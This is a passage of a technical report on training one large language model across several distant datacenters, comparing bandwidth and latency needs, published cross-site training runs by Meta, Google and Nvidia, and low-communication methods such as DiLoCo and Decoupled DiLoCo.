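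Small batches would cause worse problems inside the sites. Epoch AI assumes that developers have already solved how to coordinate the chips at each site. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each of the 3.7 million chips gets about 300 tokens per step. With batches of 63 million, each would get 17. How To Scale Your Model calculates that even a dense model on Google's chips, which are unusually well connected, needs about 100 tokens per chip before communication stops being the bottleneck. Three sites with 2,100 tokens per chip are much less likely to hit that bottleneck.

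The remaining assumptions matter less. The imagined model has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, like DeepSeek-V3. With EUROPA's ratio of 29 and the same number of active parameters, synchronization would take 7 percent of the step instead of 5, or the links would need 8.6 petabits per second. Sending the gradient in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve the data.

In the three-site example, Epoch AI's target would allow 24 milliseconds for the exchange, which is five percent of 0.47 seconds. Meeting that target without overlapping the exchange with computing would take links of about 550 Tb/s. The 20 to 30 Tb/s in the example is therefore enough only if software overlaps nearly all of the exchange with computing.

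Some companies don't have this problem because their network capacity grows with each chip they add. Google's TPU v5p chips come in pods of up to 8,960, and each chip has 50 gigabits per second of network capacity to other pods. How To Scale Your Model shows that a pod training a dense model therefore needs only about 71,000 tokens per step to keep its chips busy, however many chips it has. This doesn't hold between cities, where a government that adds 10,000 chips to a site gets no extra bandwidth to the other sites unless it also adds fiber capacity.

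### When delay matters more than bandwidth

In both designs, sending the data takes much longer than the delay. Epoch AI found the same in 2024 when it calculated both times for an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber connecting datacenters across the United States. Sending the gradient of a 16-trillion-parameter model through a single 51-terabit switch took about 5 seconds, and two trips around the loop added a delay of 0.11 seconds. In the three-site example, the exchange takes two trips between cities, a delay of 5 milliseconds. The delay would exceed the transmission time only on links of more than 2,000 Tb/s.

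A simulation by researchers at Corning, an American maker of optical fiber, seems to contradict this. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated training two GPT-3 models, with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, on up to 8,192 chips at two sites 0.3 to 1,000 kilometers apart. Below 10 kilometers, nearly all the communication overlapped with computing. At 1,000 kilometers, training the larger model on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 kilometers. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller setup with 256 chips raised the share of time spent computing by at most 0.66 percent.

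The difference arises because the simulated chips combine the gradient layer by layer, in separate synchronous exchanges, so each step incurs the delay many times. Papavasileiou and colleagues give 1 to 100 megabytes as the typical message size. A 100-megabyte message takes 1 millisecond to send over their 100-gigabyte-per-second link and another 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, so doubling the bandwidth would save only half a millisecond out of six.

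The same mistake would slow training in the three-site example. EUROPA's model has 74 layers. If the software waited for each layer's exchange to finish before starting the next, the 5-millisecond delay would occur 74 times and add 0.37 seconds to the synchronization. With 32 Tb/s links, each step would take almost 80 percent longer. If the software instead sends one layer after another without waiting, the delay occurs only once and bandwidth is again the limit.

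Papavasileiou and colleagues leave larger buckets and mixture-of-experts models to future work, so their result applies to one way of synchronizing and does not set a limit on distance. The H100's 26-fold slowdown is also hard to reconcile with the roughly fourfold slowdown they found for the older A100. In their simulation, the H100 computes about three times as fast as the A100, so these slowdowns imply that the H100s would need at least twice as long per step as the A100s at 1,000 kilometers, yet they say the H100s remain faster.

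Their general finding that delay slows training more on faster chips is sound, since there is less computing time to hide it in. They also tested hollow-core fiber, in which light travels mostly through air and arrives about a third sooner. It reduced the slowdown on H100s from a factor of 26 to 17 and helped most between 10 and 100 kilometers, where it raised the overlap by up to 25 percent. For three sites that send their gradients without pausing, it would save less than 2 milliseconds per step, so there is little reason to pay extra for it.

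Some delay remains even with perfect software. The first layer's gradient is the last to be ready, and the next step begins with that layer, so the chips must wait for at least one full exchange of a small amount of data. This adds 5 milliseconds, or 1 percent of a step, at 500 kilometers, and would add 50 milliseconds, or about 11 percent, at 5,000 kilometers. Delay therefore does not prevent synchronous training across a country or most of Europe, and even a continent-sized network would lose only a moderate amount of time.

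Long links make congestion harder to control when traffic is heavy. At 32 Tb/s and a round trip of 5 milliseconds, about 20 gigabytes of data are in transit before the sender can detect a problem. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* points out that holding back this traffic to let more urgent exchanges pass takes buffers of a comparable size, far larger than those in ordinary switches. Without such buffers, traffic between cities can interfere with exchanges inside a site and slow both. The formulas in this section assume a dedicated link without congestion, so a government should buy more bandwidth than the formulas give.

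## What companies have measured when training across buildings and regions

Companies now train frontier models across several buildings, and Google has trained them across several sites. Companies have measured only small slowdowns, but their tests were easier than the three-site example. Nvidia lost about 4 percent of its training speed when it trained a dense model on 3,072 chips split between two cities 1,000 kilometers apart. No company has published an efficiency figure for training a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on tens of thousands of chips in different cities.

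### Meta's production runs

Meta trained Llama 3 in a single building. For Llama 4, it used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, and Li and colleagues report that it has run training jobs this way ever since. Oversubscription on the links between buildings ranged from about 3:1 to 8:1.

These links were fast enough because only 11.3 percent of the traffic left its building. An 8-to-1 link can carry 12.5 percent of what the chips could send, so the traffic would just fit even if every chip constantly sent at full speed. Switches mark packets when queues start to build, and they marked fewer than 0.01 percent of the packets between buildings, compared with 0.05 percent of those inside a building.

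The buildings were probably close together. The 99th-percentile delay, which only one message in a hundred exceeds, was 85 microseconds between buildings and 40 microseconds inside one. If the extra 45 microseconds were all travel time, they would correspond to about 9 kilometers of fiber. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five adjacent datacenters to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s. This may be one of the clusters Li and colleagues describe, but they don't name the location. They call the chips' utilization high without giving a number, so it is unknown how much efficiency was lost by splitting these runs.

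### Dense models and models with many experts

Meta tested slower links on two small setups. The first is a testbed of H100 clusters joined by 48 links, which engineers can switch off. Oversubscription is 1.33 to 1 with all the links running, and rises to 4 to 1 with 16 links, 8 to 1 with 8, and 16 to 1 with 4. Other teams also needed this testbed, so Li and colleagues used it mainly for mixture-of-experts models. They tested dense models on a separate cluster of 64 H100s, where software limited the bandwidth between chips as if they were in different buildings.

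On the 64-chip cluster, they trained a dense model with 17 billion parameters in batches of about 1.4 million tokens. Up to a ratio of 4 to 1, it made little difference whether data parallelism or pipeline parallelism ran between the "buildings". Above that, data parallelism was clearly faster, and at 16 to 1 its steps took 28.47 percent less time than those with pipeline parallelism.

Data parallelism did better because pipeline traffic grows with the batch size and gradient traffic doesn't. When Li and colleagues halved the batch size, the two methods were equally fast, and at even smaller sizes pipeline parallelism was faster.

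Li and colleagues found the opposite for a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters, which they trained on 128 H100s. Pipeline parallelism was faster than data parallelism above a ratio of 4 to 1, because it keeps the experts' gradients off the long link. At 16 to 1 with 128 experts, it cut the step time by 49.4 percent.

These ratios don't carry over directly to a larger system. In the three-site example, each site's chips could send 4,000 Tb/s, while two 32 Tb/s links would carry 64 Tb/s, a ratio of more than 60 to 1. But 10,000 chips share the work of sending the gradient, so each sends data for only about 95 million parameters per step, compared with about 625 million for each of the 64 chips on one side of Meta's test. If steps took equally long, the example's 60 to 1 would be comparable to about 9 to 1 in the test, a ratio at which pipeline parallelism did better. A government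 training a model with as many experts as EUROPA's should therefore try pipeline parallelism between its sites first.

The pipeline has to give each site one continuous block of layers. Meta's production jobs instead assign layers in rotation, one at a time, which reduces idle time inside a building but sends data across the long link repeatedly. In a simulation of a dense model on 100,000 chips, Li and colleagues found that this kind of pipeline was up to 6.60 percent slower than data parallelism between buildings. Rotation would be much worse for the three sites. If the 74 layers were assigned this way, data would cross each link about 25 times per pass. That would total about 150 terabits per step in each direction, compared with 6 terabits for one block per site and 10 terabits for data parallelism.

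Li and colleagues also tested a V-shaped schedule, which assigns layers from the first stage to the last and then back to the first. This takes more computing, but the first and last stages never have to exchange data directly. It was faster than Meta's usual schedule at ratios above 8 to 1.

For data parallelism, adding up the gradients within each building first (hierarchical all-reduce) shortened steps by 6.83 percent at a ratio of 16 to 1. At moderate ratios it was slightly slower, because it takes more memory, so each chip could process only half as much text at a time.

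### Distance and lost packets

Meta's testbed also has spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long, which add the same delay as a cable route of that length. Li and colleagues used them to time individual exchanges of data but did not report a training run at that distance. The times rose linearly with distance, except for a two-gigabyte all-reduce among 16 chips, which engineers had to tune by hand beyond 100 kilometers.

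A chip that waits for each message to arrive before sending the next can't send faster than the message size divided by the delay. At 500 kilometers, where the delay is 2.5 milliseconds, 8-megabyte messages limit it to 3.2 GB/s, although its network card can send 50 GB/s. This limit matters less for the three sites if all 10,000 chips at a site share the sending, because each chip's share of two 32 Tb/s links is then only 0.8 GB/s.

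Li and colleagues simulated how distance between buildings affects the training of a dense model on 100,000 chips. When they raised the delay between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, equivalent to going from about 10 to 200 kilometers of fiber, steps took 7 percent longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10 percent longer with pipeline parallelism.

Lost packets made the slowdown from delay much worse. When the simulated network lost 0.02 percent of packets, the same increase in delay lengthened steps by 30 percent with data parallelism and 93 percent with pipeline parallelism. The standard recovery method resends the lost packet and everything sent after it. On a longer link, the sender transmits more data before it learns of a loss, so it has more to resend. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as its networks inside buildings.

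With data parallelism, each chip at the three sites sends about 255 megabytes per step. With 4-kilobyte packets and a loss rate of 0.02 percent, it would lose about 13 packets per step. If each loss delayed the step by one 5-millisecond round trip, the delays would total roughly 64 milliseconds, or 14 percent of a step. Li and colleagues suggest sending some packets twice or adding error-correcting data on routes of more than 20 kilometers. A government should also write a maximum loss rate into its fiber contract.

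Other settings that work well inside a building can fail on long links. Meta spreads each connection's packets over many paths, and the network card must track every packet still in transit. One common Nvidia card can track 512 packets, or 2 megabytes, per connection. With a delay of 1,000 microseconds, this limits a connection to 16 gigabits per second. Under this cap, simulated training with up to four connections per pair of chips was as much as 11.44 percent slower than when each connection used a single path.

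### What better planning gained

Li and colleagues also wrote a program, ScaleAcross Explorer, that searches for the fastest way to divide a model over a given set of chips and links. There are trillions of ways to split 100 layers into 20 pipeline stages, so the program estimates the step time for random samples and then refines the best ones. The table compares the program's choices with settings Meta's engineers had tuned by hand for production.

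| Test | Chips | Reduction in step time | Highest speed relative to production settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 17 billion parameters, links slowed by software | 64 | 0.12 to 64.62% | 2.83 times |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 40 billion parameters, 10 km apart | 128 | 8.93 to 54.39% | 2.19 times |
| Simulation of a production job | 100,000 | 1.04 to 8.10% | 1.09 times |

The 64.62 percent comes from the smallest test. The production settings used small batches, so the program moved pipeline parallelism to the link between the "buildings" and sent data across it less often. In the simulation of the 100,000-chip job, Meta's engineers had already chosen the best placement, so the program's gain came from using fewer pipeline stages inside the buildings. Better planning could more than double training speed for a team with a badly divided model and a poor link, but a team that has already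 tuned its full-scale run should expect a gain of only a few percent.

Planning tools can also slow training down. For the 100,000-chip job, Sailor, an earlier program for training across regions, produced settings that were at least 2.32 times slower than the ones Meta was already using. Sailor always puts pipeline parallelism on the long link and cannot divide long texts among chips.

All of these changes leave the mathematics of training the same. Li and colleagues excluded methods that synchronize less often, because changing how the model learns would make it harder for other teams to diagnose problems. They plan to consider such methods once the methods are ready for production.

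### Frontier runs at Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google trained across sites before Meta did. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, says the largest, Gemini Ultra, was trained on Google's TPU chips in multiple datacenters. Google used tensor and pipeline parallelism only within "superpods" of 4,096 chips, and data parallelism between them. Its network was fast enough to synchronize the superpods at every step. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, confirmed in DCD's *Training Gemini* that the run used several sites, with several clusters at each, but would not say how many.

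Google used the same approach for a later generation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data parallelism over several 8,960-chip pods in multiple datacenters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, was one of the strongest models when it came out, so it is the best evidence that synchronous training across datacenters can produce a frontier model.

During the run, the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. Google attributes the other 6.6 percent to hardware failures and recovery. About 4.5 percent of the computed steps were repeats, so roughly 89 percent of the time went into new steps. The 93.4 percent figure probably includes time chips spent waiting for data within a step, so it can't be used to measure how much the distance between datacenters slowed training. Google has not published the distance, the bandwidth or the number of pods.

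Google's method for handling failures would be useful to a government with several sites. Hardware failures interrupted its training run several times an hour. When a group of chips failed, the system reconfigured the remaining chips within tens of seconds, and training continued at about 97 percent of full speed. Previously, a failure stopped the whole run for ten minutes or more until replacements were ready.

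Google has since announced far larger systems. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes a network that can connect 134,000 TPUs, and a separate network that connects sites for very large runs. Google Cloud advertises that it can combine more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster. Neither announcement gives the bandwidth between sites or results from a training run.

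Even less is public about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian as saying "We had to go to multicluster training" because no single cluster had enough computing power. Two clusters can be in the same building, so this doesn't establish that OpenAI trained across buildings. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed the number of chips, the bandwidth or the efficiency. Early in the run, training was much slower than OpenAI had predicted, and engineers fixed problems while it continued. Tootoonchian named fault tolerance as the main thing OpenAI would need for another tenfold increase in scale.

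Meta has published more about Prometheus, its newest large cluster, in New Albany, Ohio. Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of chips in several connected buildings and will grow to about a million chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first phase trained Muse Wonder, Meta's current frontier model. Goodput, the share of time spent making useful progress, was more than 85 percent in pretraining and more than 90 percent in reinforcement learning. As with Gemini, these figures reflect the effects of failures more than those of distance.

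An interruption occurred about once every 47,000 chip-hours, which would be every 28 minutes in a run using 100,000 chips. The Llama 3 figures work out to about one every 51,000 chip-hours, so the chips were roughly as reliable as in that run, and Meta kept goodput high by recovering quickly. Software that restarts a run automatically may therefore matter as much as fiber for a government linking its sites.

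Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity between two regions, at least 500 times as much as the three-site example needs on each route. At 51 Tb/s per pair of fibers, that capacity would require about 310 to 940 pairs. Links out of a building are typically oversubscribed 4.5 to 1. Meta doesn't give distances or say whether any training run has used the links between regions.

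### Two links of about 1,000 kilometers

Nvidia's test is the only published one that compares a training job at one site with the same job split between two distant sites. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, a dense model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then trained it again with half of the chips in Ashburn, Virginia. Utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent, so the split run kept 96 percent of the original speed. Nvidia used hierarchical all-reduce and sent the gradients between the sites in pieces while the chips kept computing.

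The round trip took 21 milliseconds, although light needs only 10 to travel 1,000 kilometers of fiber and back. The other 11 milliseconds probably come from indirect routes and network equipment. If the routes in the three-site example are equally indirect, the delay between two sites would be about 5 milliseconds instead of 2.5.

Nvidia didn't publish the bandwidth or the batch size, but a calculation suggests that the link didn't need much bandwidth. If the chips were H100s and each batch had 10 million tokens, a step would take almost 14 seconds, and each site would have to send 5.4 terabits in that time. One ordinary 400-gigabit-per-second line would be just enough. A mixture-of-experts model with EUROPA's ratio of total to active parameters would need 29 times as much bandwidth on the same chips with the same batch size.

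The 4 percent loss may not carry over to a larger system either. On these assumptions, splitting the run added about half a second per step, but the three sites have to complete a whole step in 0.47 seconds. If most of the added time was a fixed delay in each exchange, the same software would halve their speed, whereas if it grew with the length of the step, they would lose only about 4 percent. Nvidia's figures don't show which is the case, so a government should measure the loss on its own links before it commits to a long run.

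Microsoft is building a much larger connection between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 1,000 kilometers apart in a straight line. *Infinite scale* describes a dedicated fiber network for AI and says Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber across the US in a year. Each site's internal network can connect hundreds of thousands of GB200s and GB300s. Lockwood quotes a Microsoft executive as saying the AI network supports up to 400 Tb/s. Even a tenth of that between two sites would exceed what each link in the three-site example needs.

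But these are announcements, and Microsoft hasn't published a training speed across the link. It announced the connection before it had finished the Wisconsin site. ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026) reported in June that the site was complete. Microsoft also describes the network as a way to move different kinds of work between sites, so it may use the link mostly for that rather than for one synchronous pretraining run.

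### Links that smaller operators can get

Governments are unlikely to build networks like Microsoft's. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider such dedicated networks too expensive. They instead tested an optical transport network, the kind telecom companies use to carry many customers' traffic over shared fiber. They connected 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in three datacenters with links of up to 3.2 Tb/s over 120 kilometers. They trained dense Llama 2 models, the larger with about 70 billion parameters, and sent only pipeline traffic between datacenters.

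In a standard pipeline, each stage alternates between a forward pass on new text and a backward pass on earlier text. If the corrections from a distant stage arrive late, the stage before it has to wait, and the delay spreads along the pipeline. GeoPipe gives the stages a head start of a few extra forward passes, so they still have work to do while the data travels. The delay this hides is:

hidden delay = extra forward passes × (forward time + backward time) / 2

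If a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 40, each extra forward pass hides 30 milliseconds of delay. The chips must store the intermediate results of each extra forward pass until its backward pass, so memory limits the number of extra passes.

Compared with the standard schedule, GeoPipe cut the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 78.91 percent and shortened steps by about 9.1 percent. These figures imply that the idle share fell from about 11 percent to between 2 and 3 percent. Dai and colleagues compared the two schedules on the same three datacenters, so their result doesn't show how much splitting the run across sites slowed it down.

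They also addressed packet loss. When they halved the speed of a switch port to cause congestion, the equipment stored the excess data and signaled the senders to slow down, and no chip had to resend a packet. This is encouraging for a government that rents capacity from a telecom company, though the test had plenty of bandwidth, with about 50 gigabits per second for each chip, almost eight times as much as in the three-site example.

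Companies much smaller than Microsoft can also get high-capacity links. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two datacenters 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of leased fiber and sells them to customers as one cluster. WEKA, which supplies the storage, puts the link at 136 Tb/s and the round trip at 0.9 milliseconds in its announcement, *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). If 136 Tb/s is the capacity in each direction, it is more than four times what each link in the three-site example needs. The companies have not disclosed the number of chips or the training speed.

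| Case | Distance | Bandwidth between sites | Chips | Reported efficiency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, since Llama 4 | probably under 10 km | 3 to 1 up to 8 to 1 oversubscribed | over 100,000 | "high", no figure | production runs |
| Meta, Muse Wonder on Prometheus | undisclosed; several buildings in Ohio | undisclosed for the run | undisclosed for the run | over 85% goodput in pretraining | production run |
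| Google, Gemini Ultra | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | production run |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | undisclosed | undisclosed | several pods of 8,960 | 93.4% of time computing | production run |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | production run |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 | 1,000 km | undisclosed | 3,072 | 96% of speed at one site | measured test |
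| GeoPipe | 120 km | up to 3.2 Tb/s | 64 | steps 9.1% shorter than with standard schedule | measured test |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | roughly 1,000 km | up to 400 Tb/s for the whole network | undisclosed for any one run | undisclosed | announcement |
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | 136 Tb/s | undisclosed | undisclosed | announcement |

### Tens, hundreds and thousands of kilometers

A government can plan to use several buildings within a few tens of kilometers of each other as one site if it installs enough fiber. The delay between them is a small fraction of a millisecond, and Meta's experience shows that ordinary synchronous training works at ten times the size of one site in the example. A city that can't supply 50 megawatts to one building could therefore split the chips among several.

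There is less evidence on training across hundreds of kilometers, but it favors synchronous training. Nvidia's result and Meta's simulation of a clean 200-kilometer link both suggest losses of less than 10 percent for dense models. Gemini 2.5 shows that a mixture-of-experts model can also train across datacenters, though those datacenters may have been close together. The three sites, 500 kilometers apart, would combine a very sparse model with half-second steps, and no published test covers that combination. I/O settings and packet loss could easily slow training more than the travel time of light does, so the first weeks of such a project should be spent on short trial runs.

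No company has published a measurement of synchronous training across thousands of kilometers. Nvidia's measured delay suggests that such training would be somewhat slower than the speed of light alone implies. If a 5,000-kilometer route had the same delay per kilometer, the exchange that the chips can't overlap with computing would take about 105 milliseconds, or 22 percent of a step in the three-site example. That is still tolerable on a link that loses almost no packets. Google DeepMind (2026) is working on a different solution for distant sites, where separate groups of chips train without waiting for one another.

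## Training methods that synchronize sites less often

Combining gradients at every step requires links of 20 to 30 Tb/s between each pair of the three example sites. If each site trains alone for 100 steps before the sites combine their changes, one ordinary 400-gigabit line on each route can roughly keep up. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Google found almost no loss of quality in experiments with two to four copies, while a run on three public supercomputers ended well behind its centralized baseline. All the published tests used models far smaller than EUROPA's.

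### How DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in 2023. It descends from federated averaging, a 2017 method for training one model on data that stays with many separate owners. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure, which repeats in rounds of H steps:

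1. Every site starts the round with the same parameters.
2. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, using a standard optimizer such as AdamW. It sends nothing to the other sites.
3. Each site subtracts the parameters it started with from the ones it has now. The result is its change.
4. The sites average their changes.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting parameters, and every site begins the next round from the result.

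The simplest outer optimizer would just add the average change, so that each round would start from the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement into the next one. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, write this step in two lines, where w is the shared parameters and v is an intermediate value:

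v(new) = w(old) + η × average change

w(new) = v(new) + β × (v(new) − v(old))

They use η = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the values from the original DiLoCo work. With η = 1 and β = 0, the formula reduces to plain averaging, which performed much worse in the 2023 experiments.

A site's change contains one number per parameter, like a gradient, so each exchange transfers as much data as before. But the sites exchange data only once every H steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of H. In the three-site example, each link carries 10.2 terabits in each direction per exchange. With H = 100, that averages about 0.1 terabits per step, and a run on 33 trillion tokens needs about 5,200 exchanges instead of 520,000.

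Peak traffic between sites does not fall, because the sites send all their data at the end of the round. The 30,000 chips take 47 seconds to complete a round of 100 steps, and the exchange takes another 25 seconds over a 400-gigabit line. If the chips sit idle during the exchange, training runs at 65 percent of full speed, and the three sites are still about twice as fast as one site alone. With synchronous training over the same line, three sites were 18 times slower than one.

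### What drift costs

In synchronous training, all the sites calculate each gradient from identical parameters, whereas in DiLoCo they do so only for the first step of a round. After that, each site updates its own version of the model, using text that the other sites haven't seen. If gradients changed linearly with the parameters, and in the same way at every site, averaging the versions after a round of plain gradient descent would give the same model as joint training. Gradients in real networks don't meet these conditions, so the averaged model can be worse than a jointly trained one.

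A larger H leaves more time for drift. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that drift is greater when sites have different kinds of data or do different amounts of work per round. A government can avoid most of the differences in data by shuffling the training text before dividing it among the sites.

Charles and colleagues measured how synchronizing less often affects loss in dense models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained each size with standard data parallelism and with one, two, four and eight DiLoCo copies, using H = 30 throughout and about 20 tokens per parameter for most sizes. They tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for each method, so this is the fairest comparison available. The table gives the difference in loss from standard training, so a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

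| Model size | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The reduction in model quality grows with the number of copies and shrinks with model size. Charles and colleagues fitted scaling laws to these results and predicted that training with two copies would beat standard training above several billion parameters. The prediction held when they trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

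The column for one copy explains part of this. A single copy has no other copy to exchange data with, so it differs from standard training only in the momentum step every 30 steps, which improves training by itself. At 2.4 billion parameters, two copies therefore benefit from the momentum step even though splitting the training hurts them. Compared with one copy that also uses the momentum step, two copies have 0.3 percent higher loss and eight have 1.5 percent higher.

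These small percentage changes in loss correspond to much larger changes in compute. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 billion to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times as much compute and lowered the loss by 5.4 percent. At that rate, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes roughly 25 percent more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same data that using eight copies instead of one has the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend, Epoch AI gets a factor of 6 for 10,000 copies. The same trend gives a factor of about 1.24 for three copies, so 30,000 chips at three sites would achieve about as much as 24,000 at one.

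That penalty is modest, and in the table it seems to shrink for larger models. But the largest of these runs used only about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and the three-site example trains on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter instead of 20.

Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than standard training does. Each of the three sites could therefore try processing 63 million tokens per local step instead of 21 million. Each step would take three times as long, so the same link would be sufficient with a third as many local steps between synchronizations (H). Together, the three sites would process 189 million tokens per step, slightly more than the rough estimate of the critical batch size, so a team should test this on a small model first.

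### Streaming and compression

Google's Streaming DiLoCo, from January 2025, removes most of the idle time. It divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes each at a different point in the H-step cycle, so the sites spread their data transfers over the cycle instead of sending everything at once. They also keep training while a fragment is being sent and apply the update a few steps late. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of short delays on the model as small.

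With streaming, the link has a whole round to deliver the data. The table gives the smallest H at which each link in the three-site example can keep up, assuming each step takes 0.47 seconds and the link carries no other traffic.

| Link between each pair of sites, each way | Time to exchange 16-bit changes | Smallest H, 16 bits | Smallest H, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 25 s | 54 | 14 |
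| 100 Gb/s | 100 s | 220 | 54 |
| 25 Gb/s | 410 s | 860 | 220 |
| 5 Gb/s | 2,000 s | 4,300 | 1,100 |

No real link runs at full capacity all the time, so H should be well above these minimums. At 25 Gb/s, that means more than 1,000 steps per round unless the sites compress their changes. With 4-bit changes, a 400 Gb/s link would support H = 24 or H = 30, the settings with the best published results. The evidence for rounds of 1,000 steps is much weaker, so a government that can get a 400 Gb/s link should compress the changes and keep H low.

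The delay before each update arrives depends on fragment size. Douillard, Rush and colleagues use 24 fragments and allow two training steps to send each one. In the three-site example, sending one of 24 fragments would take about one second at 400 Gb/s, or slightly more than two steps. At 25 Gb/s, it would take 17 seconds, or 36 steps. The team could shorten the delay by using more, smaller fragments, which is easy in a model with 85,000 expert matrices.

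There are two main ways to compress the changes. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits (4 in Streaming DiLoCo). Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, so many methods store what they left out and add it to a later exchange, which is called error feedback.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites that exchange changes to a model over long-distance fiber. On a tiny network of 22,000 parameters, trained until it stopped improving, 5-bit changes raised the final loss by 0.4 percent, 4-bit changes by 1.8 percent and 3-bit changes by 5.2 percent. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated even 1-bit changes, but only in early training. The number of bits a large model needs late in training is still unknown.

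In the simulation, the coordinating computer's parameters also slowly diverged from the sites' parameters when it applied the exact update and they applied the compressed one. With 4-bit changes, this raised the loss by 86 percent after 640 rounds. The increase disappeared when the coordinating computer applied the same compressed update as the sites.

Reddy calculates that a single wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometer fiber can carry 52 billion 16-bit values per second, or 158 billion 5-bit ones. In the three-site example, an exchange on one wavelength would take about 12 seconds at 16 bits and 4 seconds at 5 bits. The line can also be less reliable than telecom customers usually demand. When each simulated site missed 2 percent of the rounds, the loss rose by 0.8 percent, which was within the margin of error. But accepting that much downtime would increase the link's capacity by only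 6 percent, a much smaller gain than compression provides.

### Training without waiting for every site

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to train in lockstep, so a failure at one site stops the others. Google DeepMind's newer Decoupled DiLoCo lets each group of chips train at its own pace. A central program, the syncer, collects one fragment at a time from whichever groups are ready, applies the outer step and sends the result back. A group that goes offline gets the latest parameters when it returns.

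The syncer gives each group's change a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

A group that processes twice as many tokens in the same number of steps counts four times as much. The syncer can act as soon as one group is ready, but it waits a little longer for others if there is time.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a dense model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using eight groups and H = 24. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for standard training. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters scored 67.9 on text, compared with 68.4 for standard training. The mixture-of-experts result is useful evidence for a model like EUROPA's. Each group balances the work among its experts using only its own data, which could have made the groups' routers diverge, but the text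 score was only 0.5 points lower.

In a simulation of hardware failures on 1.2 million chips, standard training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure spent 58 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, more than five times the rate of unexpected interruptions per chip in Meta's Llama 3 run. At the Llama 3 rate, 30,000 chips would have an interruption about every hour and 40 minutes, so the three sites would gain much less from this method.

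*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than synchronous training could have. In a separate simulation with eight datacenters, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for standard training.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces waiting by never fully synchronizing the sites. They mix their parameters only enough to keep the differences between them small, and part of this mixing happens in the background. Model quality was comparable to that of ordinary DiLoCo, and communication failures disrupted training less.

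These methods also make it easier to combine different chips, which matters to a government that builds its sites several years apart. Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on eight groups of TPUs from two generations. The slowest group was 18 percent slower than the fastest. When each sync waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. With no wait, that rose to 100 percent, but the average image score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back up to 37.0.

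Another solution is to give faster sites more work. Palanciyan and colleagues combined Snellius, a Dutch supercomputer with Nvidia H100s, and LUMI, a Finnish one with AMD MI250X chips. When both did equal work, Snellius sat idle for 75 percent of each round. When Snellius was given more text per step, its idle time fell to 8 percent.

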